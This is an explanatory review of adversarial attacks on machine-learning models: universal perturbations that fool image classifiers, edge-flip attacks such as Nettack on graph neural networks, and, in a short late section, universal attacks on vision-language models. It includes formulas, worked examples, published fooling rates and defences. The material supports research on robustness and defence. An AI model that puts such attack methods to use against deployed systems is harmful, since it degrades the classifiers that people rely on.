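# Universal adversarial perturbations in image classifiers and the search for shared structural patterns in graph neural networks

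## Adversarial examples, image classifiers and graph neural networks

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier err on most inputs. The best-known examples come from image recognition, where researchers in 2016 found single patterns of faint pixel changes that caused a trained classifier to mislabel most photographs they were added to. Graph neural networks (GNNs) classify the members of a network, such as papers that cite one another or people who are friends online. An attacker can mislead a GNN by adding or removing a few links. The question is whether some fixed pattern of links can similarly make a GNN err on most inputs.

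Some work hints that graph neural networks may also be vulnerable to universal perturbations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li et al., 2020) describes work that assumes a graph contains a set of "bad actor" nodes. An attacker who flips the links between these nodes and any chosen target gets a wrong prediction for that target. Most attacks on graphs, like most attacks on images, compute a new change for each target. The universal versions borrow many of their techniques from these per-target attacks.

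### Adversarial examples and DeepFool

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model's output becomes wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ask that the changed sample stay similar to the original, for example under a distance metric. For images, the size of the change is usually measured by a norm of the perturbation $r$, the list of changes to the pixel values. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of that list, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$. Changing a hundred pixel values by 1 each and changing one pixel value by 10 both give an $\ell_2$ norm of 10, but the $\ell_\infty$ norms are 1 and 10.

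Attacks also differ in their timing and in what the attacker knows. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. An attacker without access to the real model can train a substitute, called a surrogate, and compute the perturbation on it. The perturbation transfers if it also works against the real model.

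A classifier splits the space of possible inputs into regions with one label each, and the decision boundary is the surface where two labels tie. The smallest adversarial perturbation is the shortest step across that surface. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an algorithm on this picture. They start from a case with an exact answer, a linear classifier with two classes, which computes $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and picks the class by the sign of $f$. Its boundary is flat, and the shortest way there runs along $w$:

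$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

For an "image" of two pixels, $x = (2, 1)$, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, we get $f(x) = 6 + 4 - 5 = 5$ and $\|w\|_2^2 = 25$, so $r = (-0.6, -0.8)$, a step of length 1. The new point $(1.4, 0.2)$ gives $f = 0$, which is on the boundary. To get past it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the perturbation by 1.02, which brings $f$ to $-0.1$ and changes the label. The best step depends on the norm. Under $\ell_\infty$ it lowers both pixels by $5/7 \approx 0.71$, so the largest change falls from 0.8 to 0.71 while the Euclidean length rises slightly above 1.

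Deep networks have curved boundaries and many classes. DeepFool therefore linearises: near the current input $x_i$ it replaces the network by its tangent, for which the formula above is exact. For every class $k$ other than the original one, it computes the gap $f'_k$ between the two classes' scores and the difference $w'_k$ between their gradients. The distance to that class's linearised boundary is $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$. The algorithm picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance and steps to its boundary,

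$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\, w'_l ,$$

then linearises again at the new point, and it stops once the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of the steps. Since each step is greedy, nothing guarantees that the sum is the true minimum, but the procedure usually needed fewer than three iterations.

On ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average perturbation had 0.27% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that takes a single step of fixed size along the sign of the gradient, needed 3.5% and 4.7%. Some of that gap is probably due to the set-up, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose one step size large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, whereas DeepFool fits the size to each image. Still, per-image perturbations can be extremely small, which makes them a demanding standard of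 comparison for any attack that has to use one pattern for all images.

### Graphs and graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, $X$, holds the nodes' features, such as which words occur in a document. In node classification, the model predicts the label of each node in one large graph, given the labels of a few. In graph classification, the model predicts one label for each whole graph, such as a molecule. Jin and colleagues note that most attacks concern nodes.

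Links help with node classification mainly because of homophily, the tendency of neighbours to share a label. For example, a paper's citations are good evidence of its field. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported that a two-layer network using only each node's own features reached 55.9% accuracy, while a two-layer graph convolutional network, which also uses links, reached 79.8%.

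That second model, the GCN, is the one most attack papers use. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define its two-layer form as

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

First, $X W^{(0)}$ turns each node's features into a shorter list of numbers, using learned weights. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ mixes each node's list with those of its neighbours. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, a second round repeats the mixing with new weights $W^{(1)}$, and softmax converts the result into a probability for each class. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node a link to itself, so the mix includes its own features. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the nodes' link counts, including self-links, and $\tilde{d}_i$ is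 the count for node $i$. Node $j$'s contribution to a neighbour $i$ is multiplied by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, which keeps the numbers from growing with the number of neighbours.

In each layer, every node collects and transforms information from its neighbours. Researchers call this scheme message passing. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

A five-node graph illustrates one round of mixing. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and belong to class A. Nodes 4 and 5 are linked to each other and belong to class B. Each node has one feature, the number of words typical of A minus the number typical of B. A node is classified as A if its value after mixing is positive. The example omits learned weights to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. Node 3 has a feature of −1, which is unusual for class A.

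| Node | Feature | After one round | After one round, with an added link 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −2 | −2.00 | −1.77 |
| 5 | −2 | −2.00 | −1.82 |

In the original graph every member of the triangle has $\tilde{d} = 3$, so each takes the plain average $(1 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0.33$, and node 3's neighbours correct its misleading feature. If an attacker adds a false link between nodes 3 and 4, node 3 has $\tilde{d} = 4$ and the value $-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{12}} - \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{12}} = -0.25$. The model now assigns it to class B, although no node's features have changed. The link also changes the values of the other four nodes, whereas changing one photograph does not affect an image classifier's prediction for any other.

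Evasion and poisoning are also harder to separate on graphs. Kipf and Welling train on 20 labelled nodes per class, but training also uses the features and links of all nodes, including the ones to be classified. An attacker who edits a link near a test node before training has therefore edited the training data. The attack is evasion if the model keeps its old weights, and poisoning if someone retrains it on the edited graph.

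Three small graphs recur in the attack literature:

- Cora is a citation network of 2,708 documents in seven classes, with 5,429 links in Kipf and Welling's version.
- Citeseer is a sparser citation network, with 3,327 documents in six classes and 4,732 links.
- Pol.Blogs is a network of political blogs from around the 2004 US election, and its largest connected part has 1,222 nodes and 16,714 links.

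Versions differ between papers, so two results "on Cora" may concern different graphs.

### Nettack, the standard per-target attack

DeepFool depends on small continuous steps, such as making a pixel slightly darker. Graphs do not allow such steps because an edge is either present or absent. The basic change to a graph is an edge flip, which adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, compared the gradient for entries of $A$ with the actual change in the loss after a flip and found that the two often differed, sometimes in sign. Their attack, Nettack, avoids this problem by computing the exact effect of each flip on a simplified model.

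The simplification is to drop the ReLU from the GCN. The two weight matrices then merge into one, $W$, and the class scores become $\hat{A}^2 X W$. For a target node $v_0$ with class $c_{\text{old}}$, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\text{old}}} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c_{\text{old}}} .$$

Nettack's surrogate loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score, which is the true class's margin with its sign reversed. When the loss is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target node. DeepFool also linearises the classifier, but it does so again at each step, whereas Nettack uses a single linear model throughout.

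The search is greedy. In each round, Nettack computes $\mathcal{L}_s$ for every permitted edge flip and feature change, makes the change with the highest score, and repeats the process on the altered graph until it has used up the budget $\Delta$, the total number of changes allowed. A separate test discards changes that would be too noticeable. For a direct attack, in which every flipped edge touches the target, a graph of 2,810 nodes has 2,809 possible flips per round. Zügner and colleagues keep the computation manageable with a formula that updates each entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time after a flip. As with DeepFool, the greedy choice may not be the best overall, since the best pair of flips may not include the best single flip.

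This example reuses the five-node graph, with one round of mixing instead of two. An attacker who wants node 3 misclassified can compare four direct flips. Deleting node 3's link to node 1 or node 2 lowers its value from 0.33 to −0.09. Adding a link to node 4 or node 5 lowers it to −0.25, so an attacker with a budget of one flip adds a link.

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on 40 target nodes per run, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and twenty chosen at random. The budget was the target's degree (its number of links) plus two. They retrained the GCN on each altered graph, so these are poisoning results. The table gives the share of targets that the retrained GCN still classified correctly, for the largest connected part of each graph. "Cora" is Cora-ML, a variant with 2,810 nodes.

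| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient sign method | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack through neighbours only | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The random baseline links the target to nodes of other classes without computing anything about the model, yet on Pol.Blogs it did more damage than the gradient attack. Successful attacks evidently work in large part by breaking homophily, so an attack has to beat this baseline to support any claim about a special structural pattern. The influencer attacks in the last row are much weaker, since the attacker may edit only five of the target's neighbours and never the target itself.

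The perturbations also transferred to other models for the same target. On Cora, they cut accuracy on the targets from 0.84 to 0.17 for Column Networks, another graph model, and from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk, which learns node representations without labels. The drop was less severe for Column Networks on Pol.Blogs, which still classified 0.47 of the targets correctly. Nettack's score contains only the row of $v_0$, so a flip's effect on a second node does not count towards its score. These results therefore provide little evidence about universality.

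Later work has qualified the earlier results. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, using properly tuned models, budgets of one to five flips, and targets chosen by degree as well as by margin. Nettack was still the best attack on homophilous graphs, with an average rank of 1.64, but it came second to last on two heterophilous graphs, where neighbours often have different labels. On one of these, Squirrel, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 1.9% of targets with one flip, compared with 69.9% for PR-BCD, an attack that optimises over random blocks of edges.

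They also found poisoning somewhat easier than evasion, although Zügner and colleagues had treated it as the harder task. Nettack's average misclassification rate with one flip rose from 27.8% to 32.5% when the model retrained on the altered graph. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) likewise treats poisoning as more damaging than evasion, and changes to links as more effective than changes to features.

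Degree makes a larger difference. Ngo and colleagues report misclassification rates of 0.05 to 0.28 on high-degree nodes, even without a defence. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, only 5% of the targets with at least a hundred links were still classified correctly after Nettack. The two findings are compatible because one more neighbour changes little in an average over a hundred, but a budget of degree plus two allows more than a hundred flips on such a node. Success rates on graphs are therefore hard to interpret without the budget and the degrees of the targets.

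## How one perturbation is found that fools an image classifier on most images

DeepFool computes a new perturbation for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation could fool a classifier on nearly all natural photographs. They write $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives image $x$, and they look for a vector $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

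$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images, $\xi$ limits the size of $v$, and $1-\delta$ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, adding $v$ has to change the predicted label of at least 80% of images. An image counts as fooled whenever its predicted label changes, even if $v$ corrects a mistake, such as a dog classified as a wolf. A fooling rate of 90% is therefore not quite the same as an error rate of 90%.

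### The 2016 algorithm

The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and a set of training images. It goes through the images one at a time:

1. If adding the current $v$ already changes the image's label, it skips the image.
2. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from the point $x_i + v$ to find the smallest extra push $\Delta v_i$ that changes the label.
3. It adds the push to $v$ and projects the result back into the budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping every entry of $v$ to the range from $-\xi$ to $\xi$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it means shrinking $v$ to length $\xi$ if it has become longer.

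After each pass, the algorithm measures the fooling rate on the training images. It stops if the rate has reached $1-\delta$ and otherwise makes another pass.

A made-up example with two pixels and three images shows how the pushes interact. Suppose image A's label changes once $v_1 \ge 1$, image B's once $v_2 - v_1 \ge 1$, and image C's once $v_1 + v_2 \ge 3$. The budget is $\|v\|_\infty \le 2$.

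| Image visited | Push | $v$ afterwards | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | A |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | B |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | A, B, C |

The push for B undoes the push for A, and the push for C happens to restore it. With a budget of 1.5, no $v$ could fool all three images, because fooling A requires $v_1 \ge 1$ and fooling B then requires $v_2 \ge 2$. On real images, too, the pushes are not guaranteed to be compatible enough for a high fooling rate, so the method's success is an empirical finding.

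The perturbation the algorithm finds depends on the order of the images, and the algorithm does not look for the smallest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got five perturbations for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training set. The five looked alike but were nearly perpendicular, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. The designs date from 2012 to 2016. For each network they computed $v$ from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of ten per class for 1,000 classes, and then added it to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255.

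| Network | Fooling rate, $\ell_2$ limit 2000 | Fooling rate, $\ell_\infty$ limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates are within 2.4 percentage points of the rates on the 10,000 training images, so $v$ hardly overfits. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled it on more than 30% of the held-out images.

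Both budgets are about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image, and a perturbation of this size is hard to see. DeepFool's per-image perturbations for CaffeNet averaged only 0.27% of the image's $\ell_2$ norm, so the universal perturbation is about fifteen times as large.

Any change of that size might alter some labels, so the fooling rates need to be compared with those of random vectors. Random vectors with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2000 fooled CaffeNet on about 10% of the images, while the universal perturbation of the same norm fooled it on 85%. A random vector would have to be about ten times as long to change the label of most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to correlations between distant parts of the decision boundary.

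They also rescaled several other perturbations to comparable norms, including one computed for a single random image and the sum of the per-image perturbations over the whole training set. All of these fooled far fewer images than $v$. The sum is the most informative comparison because it combines much the same components as $v$. It omits the sequential part of the algorithm, in which each step starts from the total so far and images that are already fooled add nothing.

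### Transfer between networks

To measure transfer, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each network's $\ell_\infty$ perturbation on the other five. In the table, each row is the network used to compute $v$, each column is the network attacked, and each value is a fooling rate in percent.

| Computed on | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
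| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 74.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| VGG-F | 71.8 | 93.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| VGG-16 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 46.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

The best transfer is from CaffeNet to VGG-F, at 74.0% of images fooled, and the worst is from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, at 39.2%. In the opposite direction, VGG-16's perturbation fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images. The average over the thirty pairs of different networks is 52%, and transfer works best between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. All six networks were trained on ImageNet, so the table doesn't show how well the perturbations transfer to a network trained on different data.

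### Later ways of computing the perturbation

The original algorithm handles one image at a time and runs DeepFool on each, which makes it slow. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, found that simpler methods also give better results. These methods train $v$ much as one would train a network's weights, by maximising the average loss:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + v),\, y_i\big).$$

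Here $y_i$ is the label that the network $f$ gives the clean image, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network gives that label a low probability. The attacker adds $v$ to a batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss over the whole batch with respect to $v$, takes a step in that direction, clips $v$ to the budget and moves on to the next batch. DF-UAP, a 2020 attack of this kind, uses an optimiser commonly used to train networks.

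*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DM-UAP, an attack that makes the network harder to fool while optimizing $v$. For each batch, DM-UAP first adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the network classifies the clean images with a lower loss. It then shifts the images with the same aim, and finally updates $v$ against the altered network and images. A perturbation that succeeds under these conditions should depend less on the exact weights and training images. DM-UAP is slower, taking 2 hours 21 minutes on VGG-16, compared with 28 minutes for plain batch gradients.

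Other attackers train a generator, a second network that turns a random vector into a universal perturbation. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes two such methods. One, NAG, trains the generator with two losses. The fooling loss is $-\log(1 - p_{c})$, where $p_{c}$ is the probability the attacked network still assigns to the clean image's label $c$. The diversity loss rewards the generator when two of its perturbations, added to the same image, produce different activations in a hidden layer. Without this loss, the generator could produce the same pattern for every random vector. After training, the attacker can generate as many different perturbations as needed.

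A third group of methods does not use the original training images. Fast Feature Fool (FFF), from 2017, searches for a $v$ that maximises the activations at every layer, on the theory that excessive activation corrupts the features the network extracts. A later method generates synthetic images that the network assigns to each class with high confidence, then computes the perturbation on them. DF-UAP can use unrelated photographs, such as those in the COCO dataset.

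The table compares fooling rates, in percent, when the attacker has full access to the network. The values come from the 2021 survey and the DM-UAP paper. The AlexNet value for the original algorithm was measured on CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet.

| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2016) | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
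| NAG, a generator (2018) | 96.4 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 83.8 | 87.2 |
| DF-UAP, batch gradients (2020) | 96.2 | 88.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
| DM-UAP, altered weights and images (2025) | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |
| FFF, no images (2017) | 80.9 | 56.4 | 47.1 | 43.6 | – |
| DF-UAP with COCO photographs (2020) | 89.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 79.9 |

Access to the original images matters little. Using COCO photographs instead, DF-UAP beats the original algorithm on both VGG networks. The number of images also matters less than it did in 2016. With 500 training images, DM-UAP fooled GoogLeNet on 88.1% of held-out images and VGG-19 on 96.6%. But comparisons with the original algorithm depend heavily on the implementation. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues report that the original algorithm fooled GoogLeNet at a rate of only 15.9% with 500 training images and 55.0% with 10,000, compared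 with published figures of over 30% and 78.9%.

Transfer to other networks has improved much less. DM-UAP's perturbation for VGG-19 fools VGG-19 itself on 97.8% of images, 20 points more than the original 2016 perturbation, but it fools ResNet-152 on only 55.8%, about the same as the original's 58.0%. In the 2021 survey's figures, T-UAP, an attack designed for transfer, fooled VGG-19 on 94.0% of images and ResNet-152 on 36.4%. This is a clear exception to the survey's rule of thumb that perturbations which do better on their own network also transfer better. Much of the newer methods' gains may therefore be specific to the network they attack or its close relatives.

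### Perturbations with narrower aims

A targeted universal perturbation must move images to one label that the attacker chose in advance. The attacker minimises the loss for that label instead of maximising the loss for the original one, and the success rate is the share of images that receive the chosen label. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ran DF-UAP in this form on seven convolutional networks, with eight target labels for each. The success rate averaged 79.4%, ranging from 58.4% for GoogLeNet on ImageNet to 99.7% for a network that recognises sign-language letters. Targeted perturbations are harder to transfer between networks, and the 2021 survey reports fairly low targeted success rates on most other networks.

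An attack on every class is easy to notice, because the classifier suddenly fails on everything. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, therefore computed perturbations that damage only some classes. Each batch contains equal numbers of images from the chosen classes and from the rest, and the attacker minimises the sum of two losses. For the rest, it is the ordinary loss for the network's original label. For the chosen classes, it is

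$$\mathcal{L}_t = \max\Big(0,\; z_c(x+v) - \max_{i \neq c} z_i(x+v)\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$ and $c$ is the label of the clean image. This loss reaches zero as soon as another class catches up with $c$. It then stops pulling on $v$, which leaves room for the other half of the objective.

Perturbations aimed at particular classes also lowered accuracy on the others. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, with a slightly larger $\ell_\infty$ limit of 15, a perturbation aimed at three kinds of aircraft cut accuracy on them from 86.0% to 7.3%, while accuracy on the other classes fell by 16.1 points. For VGG-16, a perturbation aimed at a group of space-related objects lowered accuracy by 20.0 points on those objects and 18.5 points on the other classes.

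In one ablation, Zhang and colleagues trained a perturbation on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, and ignored the other 95. Accuracy fell by 63.2 points on the five classes and by 53.7 points on the others. A perturbation that works on a few classes evidently works on most others too, unless the attacker takes steps to prevent it.

A patch attack can change pixels a great deal, but only in a small area, and it puts the same patch on every image. LaVAN, an attack from 2018, covers 2% of the image with visible noise. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, its targeted success rate averaged 60.1% over six networks, ranging from 27.1% to 84.8%.

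### Defences

The obvious defence is to train the network on images with universal perturbations added. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F. They computed ten perturbations, added one at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the data). A new perturbation, computed on the fine-tuned network, fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. A likely reason, according to the 2021 survey, is that the network learns to resist the fixed perturbations it has seen, and the attacker can compute others.

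Universal adversarial training, which another group proposed in 2020, keeps the perturbation moving. It solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

by updating the weights $\theta$ and the perturbation $v$ together. At each step the weights move to lower the loss and $v$ moves to raise it. An earlier method, shared adversarial training, also computed fresh perturbations during training, but it needed about 20 times the computation of normal training. Updating both at once avoids most of that cost, and Zhang and colleagues treat this speed as the method's main achievement. They add that a 2021 extension with a separate perturbation for each class improved robustness by a large margin, which suggests that the basic version left considerable room for attack.

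Sun and colleagues compared several newer defences against targeted universal perturbations. The figures are averages over six networks, or seven in the last row.

| Defence | Targeted success rate | Change in accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ten known universal perturbations | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
| Adversarial training on per-image attacks | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| The same, with the attacker's target label known | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
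| TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training | 2.2% | −11.0 points |
| DensePure, which denoises each image several times and takes a vote | 1.0% | −12.1 points |
| Selective feature regeneration, which adds repair layers to the network | 1.1% | −2.2 points |
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | −2 points |

Adversarial training on per-image attacks thus protects very unevenly against universal ones. TRADES nearly eliminates successful targeted attacks but lowers ordinary accuracy by 11 points.

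Democratic Training, Sun and colleagues' own method, is based on the observation that a universal perturbation lets a few features dominate the network's deep layers. This lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly activity is spread over the neurons. The method alters clean images to produce the same low entropy, then fine-tunes the network to classify both the altered and the clean images correctly. It uses no universal perturbations and at most 5% of the training data.

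As with the 2016 fine-tuning, the harder test is an attacker who computes new perturbations on the defended network. In this test, DF-UAP's targeted success rate against Democratic Training averaged 23.6% (range 5.8% to 40.9%), down from 81.3% on the original networks. This is a large improvement on the VGG-F result, but the targeted success rate somewhat overstates it, because many images were given a wrong label other than the attacker's. The defended networks classified only 48.6% of the perturbed images correctly. Before the defence, they classified about 81% of clean images correctly, and the defence lowered that by roughly 2 points, so the new perturbations still removed about 30 points of accuracy.

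A defence can also clean the input and leave the network unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested DM-UAP against three such defences. Its average fooling rate was 80.1% after JPEG compression, 50.9% after a trained purifier network, and 39.7% after DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The DiffPure result is weak evidence that the attack works, because two weaker attacks both scored 37.8%. This suggests that DiffPure itself changes many of the labels, whatever perturbation the image contains. Fooling rates for clean images put through DiffPure would show how many.

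### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these rates were measured on old networks, which even the 2025 papers still use. DM-UAP's main targets are AlexNet, GoogLeNet, two VGG networks and ResNet-152, and *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses the same five plus four other convolutional networks. The 2016 finding holds for ordinarily trained networks of this kind, and the fooling rates have gone up. There is less evidence that it holds for newer designs.

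Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate the patches through a mechanism called attention, whereas convolutional networks scan the image with filters. Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on four vision transformers and tested the perturbations on the five convolutional networks. The average fooling rates were 54.6% for ViT-B, 50.0% for ViT-L, 53.1% for DeiT-S and 39.5% for DeiT-B. These are close to the 52% average for transfer between convolutional networks in 2016, so transformers and convolutional networks seem to share some weaknesses.

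The experiment runs in one direction only, however, and does not measure how easily a universal perturbation fools a transformer. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which attacks a transformer for 3D vision, cites recent work on the limitations of using perturbations designed for convolutional networks against vision transformers. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 may therefore not work on a transformer. It is a separate question whether one computed on the transformer itself would fool it as often as DM-UAP fools VGG-19.

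Researchers have extended universal perturbations to vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack meant to make a model match images with the wrong texts. It adds one fixed pattern to every image. Because text is discrete, the attack changes it by consistently substituting a replacement word, within a limit on the number of substitutions. The attacker computes both parts on a surrogate model, without access to the target model, its data or its task. Substituting a word is more like flipping an edge in a graph than changing pixels is.

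*LAMP* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about several images at once. Its learned perturbation had a success rate of 70.2% on one such model, Mantis-CLIP, even with a defence in place. This rate is not comparable with a fooling rate on ImageNet. One of the paper's questions offers three possible answers, and almost any disturbance is more likely to flip a choice among three than to have a specific effect among 1,000 labels. To judge the 70.2%, we would need the rate for random noise of the same size, the control that gave 10% on CaffeNet.

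## Why a single image perturbation works on so many images

A perturbation changes an image's label by moving the image across a decision boundary. A universal perturbation has to do this for thousands of unrelated images, each near a different part of the boundary. Whether a single small perturbation can do this depends on how the directions from the images to the boundary are related.

### Aligned and orthogonal boundaries

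Suppose that each of $m$ images lies at distance $r$ from a flat boundary. Let $n_i$ be the normal for image $i$, the vector of length 1 that points straight from the image to its boundary. Adding $v$ brings the image to the boundary if

$$n_i^\top v \ge r ,$$

and a slightly longer vector crosses it. If all the normals equal the same vector $n$, then $v = r\,n$ works for every image, and its length is only $r$. If the normals are mutually orthogonal, $v$ needs a component of at least $r$ along each of $m$ perpendicular directions. Its squared length is then at least $m r^2$, and the shortest solution, $v = r\sum_i n_i$, has length $r\sqrt{m}$. For 100 images that is ten times $r$.

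Real normals are somewhere in between. If every pair of normals has the same inner product $c$, the shortest vector that reaches every boundary has length

$$\|v\|_2 = r\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,c}} .$$

| Inner product $c$ | Length for 100 images | Length for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (orthogonal) | 10 $r$ | 100 $r$ |
| 0.01 | 7.1 $r$ | 10 $r$ |
| 0.1 | 3.0 $r$ | 3.2 $r$ |
| 1 (identical) | $r$ | $r$ |

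The required length keeps growing as images are added if the normals are orthogonal, but levels off at $r/\sqrt{c}$ if they have even a small positive correlation. At $c = 0.01$, a perturbation that works on a million images is hardly longer than one that works on 10,000. Universality therefore requires correlated normals, but the correlation can be weak. The universal perturbation for CaffeNet was about fifteen times as long as DeepFool's average per-image perturbation, which in this model corresponds to $c \approx 0.004$. This estimate is rough because real boundaries are curved, their distances from the images vary, and the perturbation fooled 85% of the images rather than all of them.

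The normals must also have the same sign. A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, so the normals are $n$ for one class and $-n$ for the other. These normals lie on one line, yet any vector that pushes the first class towards the boundary pushes the second away from it. If the classes are the same size, a universal perturbation can fool the classifier on at most half of the images.

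### The singular-value experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for this correlation in CaffeNet in 2016. For each of $n$ validation images, they computed the smallest adversarial perturbation, which is normal to the decision boundary. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and used them as the columns of a matrix $N$, whose singular values describe how the columns are spread over perpendicular directions. If the columns are identical, one singular value is $\sqrt{n}$ and the rest are zero, while if they are orthogonal, all $n$ singular values are 1. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly, so relatively few directions account for much of the normals' spread.

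They then drew a random vector of $\ell_2$ norm 2000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not been used to compute $N$. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of them, compared with about 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from all directions. Since these images were new, the shared directions can't be an accident of the sample. Shared directions would also explain why the 2016 algorithm needs so few training images.

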